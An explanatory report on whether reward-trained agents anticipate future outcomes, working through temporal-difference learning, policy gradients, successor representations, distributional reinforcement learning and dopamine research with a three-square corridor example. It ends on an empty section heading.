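# Whether reward-trained agents anticipate future outcomes beyond immediate reward

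## What does it mean for a reward-trained agent to anticipate the future?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, using a number called the reward that it receives after each action. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models. In the handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto stresses that the reward only evaluates the action taken and does not show which action would have been best. The reward also often comes late. A chess program may get nothing until checkmate, thirty moves after the move that decided the game.

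Many training methods handle delayed reward by teaching the system to estimate how much reward is still to come. Expecting things, looking ahead and planning would be quite different processes inside such a system, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

### The vocabulary, in a corridor

A simple example is a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with an exit beyond C. The *agent* is the system that learns and acts. At each step it is in a *state*, or situation, which here is the square it occupies, and it takes an *action*, either stepping forward or waiting. Stepping forward from C earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Everything else earns 0.

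The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counted for less. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight through from A has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. Barto describes an agent as more far-sighted the closer γ is to one. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. Walking and waiting both give zero reward in A and B, so training then gives the agent no reason to move until it happens to be in C.

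A *policy* is the rule that chooses actions, such as "always step forward". In modern systems it is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The *value* of a state is the return expected from it if the agent follows a given policy. In symbols, with r for the reward at each step,

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], starting from state s.

Under "always step forward", A has a value of 0.81, B of 0.9 and C of 1. An *action value*, or Q-value, is the value of taking a particular action first and following the policy after that. At A, stepping forward has a value of 0.81 and waiting has a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because waiting delays the reward by one step and brings no extra reward.

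Some agents have an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates value to help train the actor. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) uses a standard rule in which the change to the policy is proportional to the return minus the critic's estimate. If the critic values state A at 0.5 and the return is 0.81, the difference of 0.31 makes the action taken there more likely next time. The critic usually learns its estimates through temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Once training ends, the actor can choose actions without the critic.

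A *model* of the environment predicts how the world responds to actions, for example that moving forward from A leads to B and gives a reward of 0. A *model-based* agent uses such a model to choose its actions. Its designers may supply the model, or a dedicated part of the agent may learn it. MuZero, a game-playing program, learns a model and searches through it before each move. A *model-free* agent has no such component and learns a policy, values, or both directly from experience.

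### Four senses of "anticipate"

Said of the agent in the corridor, "it anticipates the exit" could mean any of these:

1. Delayed reward has shaped the agent's behaviour.
2. The agent holds an estimate of the total reward to come.
3. The agent represents which outcomes will come, and when.
4. The agent considers possible futures while it is deciding.

Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, made similar distinctions for animals and machines. Their "implicit" anticipation covers reactive systems that behave cleverly without explicit knowledge of consequences. "Payoff" anticipation, where they put model-free reinforcement learning, means predicting how much reward each action will bring. They distinguish predictions that help perception from predictions of future states that help decisions, and treat planning as an advanced form of the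 latter. Their categories match the list above only loosely, but in both, a system can have the simpler kinds of anticipation without the richer ones.

**Shaped behaviour.** Suppose an agent in a corridor consists only of a table that lists the action "forward" for each of three positions, A, B and C. Training could produce this table by running the agent through the corridor many times and making the actions in high-return runs more likely. A reward at the far end led to the "forward" entry for A, so delayed reward shaped the behaviour, but the table contains no estimate of how much reward is coming. If the reward were removed, the agent would still walk to the exit exactly as before, until more training changed the entries.

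Behaviour alone can establish this first kind of anticipation if we train the same agent again with γ = 0, or with no reward at the exit, and check whether it still sets off from A. Watching a single trained agent walk to the exit is weaker evidence, because it may have tended to walk forward before it received any reward. This concern is small for a network that starts from random weights, but large for a language model because it has learned from a great deal of purposeful human writing before reward training.

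If the agent also has a critic that stores values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for A, B and C, it has a correct estimate of future reward. But the value at A would also be 0.81 if the agent were about to receive a reward of 0.81 immediately, or to toss a fair coin for 1.62, so the number doesn't specify B, C or an exit.

The estimate is easy to read when the agent has a critic, because the critic outputs it, and researchers can then compare it with the returns that follow. For a network with no such output, they train a *probe*, a small classifier or regressor that predicts a quantity from the network's internal activations. Testing whether the estimate affects behaviour requires an *intervention*, in which researchers deliberately change the activations and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. In the corridor agent, overwriting the critic's 0.81 with 0 after training would not change the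 agent's next step, because the actor does not use that number. By contrast, an agent that acts by comparing action values would wait at A if its value for "forward" there were lowered below 0.729.

**Predicted outcomes.** A third table might record, for A, that B comes after one step, C after two, and the exit with its reward after three. This is a forecast of what will happen and when. The agent could still choose every action from its "forward" entries and never use the forecast. Even if it did use the forecast, it might consult only one stored future without considering any alternative.

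The corridor also shows how a probe can mislead. The agent's square determines everything that follows, so a probe that detects only "A" can report "reward in three steps" with perfect accuracy. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) count a representation as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input would give the same answer. A corridor agent whose input names its square fails this condition. A serious test needs a world in which the future is hard to read off the present scene, and a baseline probe that is given only the input.

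Their definition of a world model does not require prediction, though. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network turns camera images into a position on a floor plan. This counts as a world model even though it represents only where the robot is now. They deliberately leave the ability to simulate the effects of actions out of the definition. So finding a "world model" inside an agent does not by itself show that the agent predicts anything, let alone that it plans.

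**Considering futures.** A planning agent at A would consider the sequences "forward, forward, forward" and "wait, forward, forward, forward", predict the outcome of each, calculate their values as 0.81 and 0.729, and go forward. Its behavior would look exactly like that of an agent using the three-entry table.

One way to distinguish a planner from an agent that acts on stored action values is to change the reward after the agent has learned the corridor. The experimenter places the agent directly in C, lets it discover that the exit now gives a reward of −1 instead of 1, and returns it to A. A planner that has updated its model stays there. An agent that acts on stored values heads for the exit again, because its value for A is still 0.81 and will fall only after further runs. Psychologists use similar tests on rats to see whether an animal presses a lever from habit or because of what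 the lever delivers. But Butz and colleagues point out that an agent may have already revised its stored values by rehearsing with an internal model, and that observers often cannot distinguish this from planning on the spot by behaviour alone. The test is therefore inconclusive if the corridor agent had time to rehearse between C and A.

Firm evidence of planning therefore has to come from inside the agent. It must show that the agent represents candidate courses of action before it acts, that their predicted consequences affect which one it chooses, and that altering these representations changes what it does. The four senses also do not build strictly on one another. For example, a planner with a map of the corridor and its reward would walk to the exit on its first run, before any reward had shaped its behavior.

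### Stored verdicts or learned planning

Researchers have had two opposed expectations about model-free agents.

On the first view, such an agent has only stored evaluations and habits. Barto's reasoning is that an agent with correct state values and a model of the immediate effects of its actions needs to look only one step ahead, because the values already sum up what later behaviour will bring. With correct action values, it need not look ahead at all. In the corridor, it compares 0.81 with 0.729 and takes the action with the higher value. Training has already connected A to the distant exit, so the agent only has to look up the stored values. Training also rewards the agent only for collecting reward, not for knowing that C follows B, so there seems little reason to think the agent has formed a picture of the future that training did not require.

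The second expectation, that a reward-trained agent may learn to search, comes from the size of real problems. A corridor needs a table of only three entries, but chess has far too many positions for any table. Guez and colleagues argue that a simple network will struggle to predict accurate values across so many possibilities, whereas a search can compute the value of the one position at hand. Because training on reward favours whatever scores well, it may produce a learned search procedure if the network is large and flexible enough, especially if it can run several rounds of computation before each move. They hypothesised that this could happen in a network whose design does not imitate any planning algorithm. Similarly, Li and colleagues cite evidence that navigation agents with no explicit model develop internal representations that look like maps of their surroundings.

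These positions conflict less than they seem to. The first is clearly right about a table of values, but for a large network, both are conjectures about what training will find. The term "model-free" refers to a component the engineers left out, and is little evidence of what the network learned in training. Barto's argument shows only that an agent that already has correct action values doesn't need to look ahead. It doesn't explain how a network arrives at those values for a position it has never seen. The network might plan internally and output the result as a single number.

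### What counts as planning

Some definitions of planning settle this dispute without any examination of the agent's network. The usual definition in reinforcement learning requires the agent to consult an explicit model of the world to find the actions with the best consequences. MuZero meets this definition, but a model-free agent cannot, whatever it computes, because it has no explicit model.

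Guez and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which a network learns from examples to copy a planner almost perfectly, and they ask whether a definition should rule it out. They prefer to judge by behaviour, and say that a planning agent should generalise to new situations with relative ease, learn from fairly little data, and do better with extra time to think. This makes the question testable, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that other mechanisms, such as complex learned heuristics, might produce the same behaviour.

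Their own definition sits between the two. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. How it makes the predictions is left open, so a model-free agent may qualify, but it has to earn the description by what goes on inside it. They argue that this is close to usage elsewhere. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and a definition from neuroscience speaks of selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. (Read loosely, the neuroscience definition would let in a plain table of action values. The requirement to form plans keeps it out.)

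The definitions part company over agents that have no explicit model:

| Agent | Explicit model required | Behaviour only | Forms, evaluates and follows plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored action values | No | No: fails on new layouts | No |
| Program that searches a learned model before each move | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model-free network that weighs plans internally | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model-free network with good heuristics that also improve with extra computation | No | Yes | No |

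The last two rows are in dispute, and this report adopts the definition in the final column because only that definition separates them. It covers planning at the moment of decision, which Bush and colleagues distinguish from "background planning", where an agent uses a model during training to improve its policy or its values. A corridor agent that rehearses between runs and then acts from its table does only background planning.

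The looser definition makes evidence harder to get. Researchers can point to the model and the search in MuZero, but in a model-free network they have to guess which concepts a plan would use, probe for them, check whether plans form and improve before the agent acts, and then alter a plan to see whether the behaviour changes. Bush and colleagues followed these steps on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Evaluation is the hardest condition to check, because a network might represent one good route and follow it without comparing it with any other. *Look-ahead* is the safer term for that case. It means that the agent represents a later move or event and uses it to choose the present action, whether or not it compared alternatives.

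## How does temporal-difference learning produce long-run predictions?

Standard training methods deliberately build only one kind of anticipation, an estimate of the total reward to come. The agent needs this estimate before most of that reward has arrived, so temporal-difference (TD) learning compares each estimate with the next one rather than with the final outcome.

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained temporal-difference (TD) learning with a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A forecaster who learns only from outcomes waits until Saturday and then corrects the whole week's forecasts. A TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as it makes Tuesday's forecast.

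### From the return to the update

In the definition of value, V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], every term after r₁ contains at least one γ, so one γ can come outside a bracket:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …) ].

The inner bracket is the return from the next state, s′, and its expected size is V(s′). So, writing r for the next reward,

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ].

In the corridor, calculating each value from the next gives the same results as before. The value is 1 for C, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for B, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for A.

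The last step assumes the Markov property, meaning that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. If the route into B changed what happened after B, B would have no single value to pass back to A.

Someone who knew the rules of the corridor could solve the equation from the exit backwards. A learning agent has only the step it has just taken and its current table of estimates, which may be badly wrong. TD learning uses those instead. After moving from s to s′ and receiving r, the agent makes the update

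V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

The target is r + γV(s′), and the quantity in square brackets is the TD error. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. At α = 1 the target replaces the old estimate, which is a poor choice if rewards vary by chance. A small α averages the targets over many visits.

Bootstrapping means using a learner's own later estimate as the target for an earlier one. In their 2018 textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto describe it as learning "a guess from a guess".

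### The corridor, run by run

Suppose the agent always steps forward, all values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The agent updates each square's value when it leaves that square.

On the first run, the steps out of A and B bring no reward and lead to states whose estimated values are 0, so the TD errors at A and B are 0. Only the step out of C produces a nonzero error, which raises C's value from 0 to 0.5. On the second run, B's target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its value rises halfway there, to 0.225. A's value stays at 0 because the agent left A before B's value changed. On the third run, A's target is 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025, and its value rises to 0.101.

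| After run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The prediction moves back one square per run. Each update compares a square only with the next one, but over successive runs these updates chain together and give A the right value for a reward three steps away.

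Once the values have settled, every TD error is zero. The agent still receives the reward at the exit, but its values don't change, because C's value already predicts that reward. If the exit stopped giving a reward, the TD error at C would be −1 on the next run, and the decrease in value would spread back to earlier states at the same pace as the original increase.

That pace is a handicap in long tasks. In a corridor of 100 squares, the first square's value would stay at 0 until run 100. Sutton points out that working backwards through a stored run avoids the delay. In the three-square corridor, a single backward pass gives C a value of 0.5, B 0.225 and A 0.101. However, the agent must store the whole run and can learn nothing until it ends.

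### Learning from the outcome instead

Monte Carlo methods do without bootstrapping. They wait for the run to end and move each estimate toward the return G that actually followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[ G − V(s) ].

This is clearly better in the corridor, because bootstrapping just slows learning in an environment with no randomness. After one run the values are 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, whereas one-step TD needs five runs to raise A's value to 0.405.

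Temporal-difference (TD) learning is worthwhile because outcomes depend partly on chance. Sutton imagines a board-game position that has led to a loss in 90% of many past games. A player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A Monte Carlo learner records the new position as a winning one. A TD learner rates it close to the bad position, whose rating is based on many games rather than one lucky win.

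Sutton also ran the comparison on a random walk. A marker starts in the middle of seven squares and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end, and the task is to predict the chance that it finishes on the right. He made 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learners went over each set repeatedly until their estimates stopped changing, one-step TD had the smallest average error and learning from outcomes had the largest.

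Temporal-difference (TD) learning can predict better than Monte Carlo learning, even though Monte Carlo learning, which uses final outcomes, fits the training data as closely as possible. Sutton and Barto explain why with eight short runs. One starts in state X, moves to state Y and ends with no reward. The other seven start in Y, and six of them end with a reward of 1. Both methods value Y at 0.75 because six of the eight visits to Y led to a reward. Monte Carlo learning values X at 0, the only return observed after X, while TD learning values X at 0.75 because X led to Y. The value of 0 fits the past data perfectly, but 0.75 is probably the better prediction for the next run that starts in X.

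If one-step TD goes over a fixed set of runs until its value estimates settle, it reaches the values that would be exactly right if the observed frequencies of rewards and of moves between states were the true ones. Building a model of the environment from the same data and calculating with it would give the same values. A full model of n states needs on the order of n² entries, while the TD learner stores only n values. Good value estimates are therefore weak evidence that an agent has a model, since TD can produce the same estimates without one.

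All this assumes the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state. Sutton gives a case where TD does badly because a bad position always wins if a new position came before it, and loses otherwise. A TD learner that sees only the current position rates the new position too low, because it passes back the bad position's low rating.

TD(λ) mixes the two approaches. Each TD error corrects the estimate for the state just left and, more weakly, the estimates for the states before it. The correction is multiplied by γλ for each step back. At λ = 0 this is one-step TD, and at λ = 1 it amounts to learning from the full return. With λ = 0.8, the first run through the corridor gives estimates of 0.5 for C, 0.36 for B and 0.26 for A.

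When Sutton presented each training set only once, a λ of about 0.3 worked best. At λ = 0, information moved back to earlier states too slowly. Sutton and Barto show four other test problems in which an intermediate λ generally did best. They recommend using an intermediate λ when data are scarce and rewards come late, but say the extra computation often isn't worthwhile when a simulator can generate data with little computation.

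### A value is a forecast for one policy

The value of A is 0.81 only for an agent that always steps forward. With the same corridor and reward, the value is about 0.61 for an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to move or wait. A value is partly a prediction of the agent's own later behavior, so it goes out of date when the policy changes.

This matters most for methods that learn action values and use them to act. Sarsa takes its name from the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Its target is

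r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning uses

r + γ max Q(s′, ·),

the value of the best-looking next action, whatever the agent really does. Agents of both kinds usually take the action with the highest value but now and then pick one at random, so that they keep exploring.

Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and Sarsa on a grid with a cliff along one side. Each step gives a reward of −1, falling off gives −100, and the agent acts at random on a tenth of its steps. The Q-learning agent learned the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and followed it, but random steps occasionally took it over the cliff. The Sarsa agent's values reflected the effect of its own random steps, so it took a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward during training.

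The Q-learning agent's values were correct for an agent that never explores, but this agent was still exploring. A value can therefore look too optimistic compared with the returns that follow it because it describes a different policy from the one the agent is following. Anyone testing a value estimate first has to establish which policy it is supposed to describe.

### Acting for the long run without a forecast

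Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. The classic example, REINFORCE, waits until a run ends and then makes each action taken more likely in proportion to the return that followed it.

Suppose the policy is initially equally likely to step forward or wait at A. A straight walk to the exit has a return of 0.81. With a step size of 0.5 and the soft-max, the usual formula for turning preferences into probabilities, one such run raises the chance of stepping forward at A from 0.5 to 0.60. A run that begins with a wait also makes waiting more likely, but by less, because its return is only 0.729. Over many runs, stepping forward becomes the more likely action.

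It wins slowly, since every action gets some encouragement. Subtracting a baseline, usually the estimate of the state's value, helps. With a baseline of 0.77, the straight walk scores +0.04 and the delayed one −0.04, and the average direction of learning stays the same. Actor–critic methods go a step further and use r + γV(s′) in place of the full return, so the TD error trains the actor as well as the critic. (Sutton and Barto keep the word "critic" for this bootstrapping case. Many researchers use it for a learned baseline too.)

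The methods differ in what they leave behind when training ends:

| Method | What drives learning | Value estimate in the finished agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo prediction | Full return | Yes |
| TD(0) and TD(λ) | Later estimates, mixed with more of the actual rewards as λ rises | Yes |
| Sarsa | Reward plus value of the next action taken | Yes, and the agent acts on it |
| Q-learning | Reward plus value of the best next action | Yes, and the agent acts on it |
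| REINFORCE | Full return | None |
| REINFORCE with a learned baseline | Full return minus the baseline | Yes, but the policy can act without it |
| Actor–critic | TD error | Yes, in the critic, but the actor can act without it |

Plain REINFORCE produces an agent like the table of "forward" entries, which acts for the long run without a forecast. It stores preferences rather than predictions. A Q-value settles at a particular number, such as 0.81, but a preference has no such number to settle at, so the preference for the best action can keep growing for as long as training continues. If the exit had given a reward of 10 instead of 1, the finished policy would still be to step forward everywhere.

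Sutton and Barto give an example of how little such an agent needs to store. In another three-square corridor, every step gives a reward of −1, all the squares look the same to the agent, and the middle square reverses the controls. The best available policy is to press "right" with a probability of about 0.59, which gets the agent out in 11.6 steps on average. REINFORCE came close to that. An agent that picks the action with the higher value and explores on a tenth of its steps needs more than 44 steps, even if it favours the better button, because it presses the same button on nearly every step. The successful agent's policy is a single probability, which was shaped by delayed reward but doesn't represent where the exit is or when the agent will reach it.

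Policy-gradient training without a critic does not require a large network to compute anything like a value, but the network might still do so when choosing an action.

### When the estimates are sure to converge

Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates predictions using other predictions, so it could easily fail to reach the correct ones. According to Sutton, nobody had proved before 1988 that any TD method converges to the correct predictions. He proved that the predictions of one-step TD converge, on average, to the true expected outcomes if every run is certain to end eventually, the step size is small enough, and the descriptions of the states are linearly independent. Linear independence means that no state's description is a weighted sum of the others', and a table with one entry per state meets this condition.

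Later convergence results are stronger. Sutton and Barto report that, for a fixed policy and a table of values, one-step TD converges to the true values with probability 1 if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. It must shrink slowly enough that the estimates can reach the true values from any starting point, and fast enough that the noise dies away. With a constant step size, the estimates keep fluctuating around the true values.

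When the policy changes during learning, convergence requires stricter conditions. Q-learning converges to the optimal action values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Sarsa also needs exploration to fade out, so that the agent eventually always takes the action with the highest value.

Tables are useless for large problems, where most states turn up once or never. The next simplest choice is a linear estimate, a weighted sum of features of the state. One-step TD still converges here, provided that the agent updates states as often as its own policy visits them. But it may not converge to the best estimate the features allow. The guarantee is that

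error of TD ≤ 1/(1−γ) × lowest possible error,

where "error" means the squared error averaged over the states the agent visits. At γ = 0.99 the TD estimate could be up to 100 times worse than the best one. That is a worst case, though the gap does show up in practice. When Sutton and Barto grouped a 1,000-state random walk into ten blocks with one value each, TD's final estimates were further from the truth than the Monte Carlo ones.

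Bootstrapped estimates can grow without limit if the updates don't match how often the policy being evaluated visits each state, for example because the data come from a different policy. Sutton and Barto note that almost all the useful convergence results are for linear or simpler estimates. Most modern critics are deep networks, so the theory gives a reason to expect sensible values but doesn't guarantee them, and researchers have to check the values against the returns that follow.

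REINFORCE also has a convergence guarantee under similar conditions on the step size: it converges to a policy that small changes cannot improve. The guarantee does not cover predictions, because the method works without them.

### How far ahead γ reaches

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, for ever. Its return is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

Researchers often call 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the agent's horizon in steps. It is 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

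The horizon is a rough scale rather than a cut-off. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its size, and one 500 steps away for about 0.7%. In a steady stream of rewards, the first 100 steps supply only 63% of the discounted total. A large enough reward can matter even from well beyond the horizon. For example, a reward of 1,000 points that is 500 steps away adds nearly 7 points to the return.

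The horizon is also measured in steps, so its length in time depends on how often the agent acts. With γ = 0.99, a robot controller that acts 20 times a second has a horizon of five seconds, while a program that places one stock order a day has a horizon of more than three months.

Setting γ to 0.999 includes distant rewards in the quantity the agent is trying to estimate, but doesn't ensure that the estimate is accurate. With one-step TD, information about those rewards moves back only one step per run. The factor in the linear guarantee also grows, from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 1,000 at γ = 0.999. A high γ is therefore evidence about the training objective, but only weak evidence that the agent predicts anything a thousand steps ahead.

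### Dopamine as a TD error

Animals may learn in a similar way. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that neurons releasing the chemical dopamine signal a TD error. The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes how these neurons in monkeys fired at unexpected juice. When a visual signal reliably came first, they fired at the signal instead, and their firing dropped if the juice failed to arrive. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in mice. They used light to stimulate neurons in the striatum whose activity resembles a value. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began, stayed below normal while it held steady, and dipped when it ended. A TD error follows the same pattern. With a constant value V and no reward, it equals γV − V, which is negative when γ is below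 1. From the size of the effect they estimated a γ of about 0.53 per second. In 2022, however, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that the brain instead looks back from each reward for its likely causes, and that dopamine signals a causal link. Burke, Taylor and colleagues, including Jeong, found support for this account in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026). Mice that heard a tone before each drop of sugar water needed 94 pairings to learn the link when the pairings came a minute apart, but only about nine when they came ten minutes apart. Standard TD models leave the step size α free and do not predict that learning per pairing speeds up in proportion to the gap. A modeller could make α grow with the gap between rewards, so the result is stronger evidence against the usual TD model of animal learning than against the TD error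 itself. The two camps also disagree about other experiments. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) contests a study by Qian and colleagues that had favoured forward-looking prediction.

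## What does a value leave out about the expected future?

A value is a single number, and different futures can produce the same one. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone with two routes. The lower route has four coins worth 1 point each, which the drone collects one by one from its second step. The upper route has only a treasure chest worth 4 points, which the drone reaches at its fifth step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the value is 3.52 for the lower route and 3.26 for the upper one. If the chest were worth 4.33 points, the two values would be equal, and nobody could tell from them that one route gives its reward over four steps and the other all at once.

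A value also averages over chance. Suppose one action always earns 0 points, and another wins or loses 1 point depending on a fair coin toss. Both have a value of 0. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this matters in fields such as robotics and finance, where two actions with the same expected return can carry very different risks.

The missing detail also becomes important when the world changes after training, or when somebody wants to know which outcome lies behind a choice.

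### When the reward changes

In the reward-change test, the reward at the corridor's exit changes from 1 to −1, and the agent discovers this only in C. After C's value has settled at −1, the stored values for B and A are still 0.9 and 0.81. With α = 0.5, A's value takes three full runs to fall to 0, and the agent receives the penalty at the end of each run.

The agent cannot correct the 0.81 by calculation, because the number merges how soon the agent reaches the exit with how much it earns there. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores the two separately. Its main part is a table of expected visits, with later visits discounted:

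M(s, x) = E[ 1(s₀ = x) + γ·1(s₁ = x) + γ²·1(s₂ = x) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The square where the agent starts counts as a visit.

| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A separate list holds the immediate reward for each square, which is 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. To get the value of a square, the agent multiplies each entry in that square's row by the matching reward and adds the results. For A this gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Once the agent records the new reward of −1 for C, the same calculation gives −0.81, without the agent taking another step through the corridor.

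TD learning can fill in the table of visits. After a move from s to s′, the agent updates the whole row for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[ 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ],

where 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for s and 0 everywhere else. This is the ordinary value update with visits in place of reward. If all entries start at 0 and α is 0.5, the entry for C in A's row is 0, 0 and 0.101 after the first three runs. Those are also the first three values that TD learning gave A in the original corridor, because the only reward there was a 1 in C.

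The review *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes predictive models, which can be used to answer almost any question about the future given enough computation, from predictive representations, which store the answers to certain questions in advance. An ordinary value stores only how much reward to expect. The successor representation stores how often the agent can expect to visit each place, so it can still be used to predict reward when the rewards at those places change.

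The new values are still only approximate. With the penalty in place, stepping forward from A has a value of −0.81 and waiting has a value of 0.9 × −0.81 = −0.729, so an agent that compares the two will wait. Waiting is the right choice, but its value is wrong, because an agent that waits forever loses nothing. The table still describes the old policy, so −0.729 is the value of waiting once and then walking to the exit.

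Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, ran a similar test in a simulated maze. Each agent first wandered at random. The researchers then put a reward on one square and repeatedly placed the agent there, never letting it walk there from another square. On its first attempt from the start, the agent with a successor representation had values that pointed along the shortest path to the reward. A comparison agent with ordinary TD values had learned nothing about the route, even though it could use a model to look one step ahead.

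### When the layout or the policy changes

Suppose the exit still gives a reward of 1, but a wall now blocks the step from B to C. The experimenter places the agent in B, where it finds the way blocked, and the visits to C in B's row soon drop to zero. A's row still lists 0.81 visits to C, because the table stores the total without recording that it depended on the step from B to C. The agent therefore sets off from A toward a reward it cannot reach. Russek and colleagues found the same failure when they blocked a passage in their maze, and no setting of the learning parameters fixed it. An agent with a map would delete the blocked connection and recompute its route.

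A change that calls for a new policy causes a different failure. Suppose that a second corridor leads off from A, and that the agent has learned to turn back after the first square because it found nothing there. The experimenter then shows the agent a reward of 10 at the far end. Under the agent's policy, the expected number of visits to that spot is 0, so the reward contributes 0 × 10 = 0 and the agent ignores it. In a maze built on this principle, Russek and colleagues tested a version that rebuilt its table of visits from an up-to-date map before each decision. It failed too, because it assumed that the agent would keep behaving as before. A third version replayed 10,000 remembered steps between runs, each time assuming the best next action under the new rewards, and it found the better route. However, it did this planning in the background and then acted from stored results. People fall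 somewhere in between. In an experiment described in *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019), they coped better with changed rewards than with changed routes, but handled both to some extent.

The successor representation also doesn't show exactly when the agent will reach a state. An entry of 0.81 for C could mean that the agent will certainly arrive in two steps, or that it has a 90% chance of arriving in one. And a table for n states needs n² entries, which is too many for a game like chess.

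### Predictions of other signals

TD learning works for any signal that the agent can measure at each step. A *general value function* replaces the reward with such a signal, o:

Q_o(s, a) = E[ o₀ + γo₁ + γ²o₂ + … ], starting with action a in state s.

A general value function can predict a signal such as the fuel a taxi burns, or a 1 whenever a robot bumps into something. The successor representation is a set of general value functions, one for each state, whose signal is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

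*Successor features* make the idea practical in large worlds by predicting a few properties of states instead of the states themselves. Carvalho and colleagues use the example of a kitchen robot whose features record whether it can see an apple, milk, a fork or a knife. The robot has learned one policy for opening the fridge, which leads to apples and milk, and another for opening the drawer, which leads to forks and knives. If a new task gives a reward of 1 for milk, the robot multiplies each policy's predicted features by the new rewards and finds that "open the fridge" has the higher value. The robot can repeat this comparison at every step and follow whichever known policy has the highest value. If the new task's reward is a weighted sum of the training tasks' rewards, and the predictions are correct, the resulting behavior is at least as good as any single policy the robot already had.

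The features limit what the robot can adapt to. Designers have usually chosen them by hand, and if no feature records temperature, the robot's predictions are useless for a task that rewards cold milk. A related method, the successor model, treats discounted visits as a probability distribution, so a program can sample a likely future state without simulating the steps in between. The sample doesn't show exactly when the agent will reach that state.

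*Distributional* reinforcement learning keeps the reward as its signal but learns how the return varies. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, take the averages out of the usual equation for action values and get

Z(s, a) ≗ R + γZ(S′, A′),

where Z is the return as a random quantity, S′ and A′ are the next state and action, and ≗ means "has the same distribution as". For the coin toss, Z is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, while the safe action has a Z of 0 every time. Their program C51 learns a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns, and it scored much better on Atari video games than a similar agent that learned only averages.

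The spread of a return distribution describes chance in the world and does not measure how unsure the agent is. An agent that has tossed the coin once and won may predict a narrow distribution around 1 and be badly wrong. Learning the distribution accurately is also hard. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares current methods and finds that none is accurate for every kind of distribution. Even a perfect distribution of returns would not show when the rewards arrive or what brings them.

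Most of these agents ignore the spread when choosing actions and take the action with the highest average return, as an ordinary agent does. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in many settings with tables or linear estimates, a distributional learner and an ordinary one given the same experience have exactly the same averages at every moment, and so behave identically. With deep networks the two behave differently, and the distributional agents often score higher. One proposed reason is that the extra predictions help the network learn useful features. If so, those predictions would improve training without being used to choose actions.

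### Can the outcome be worked out afterwards?

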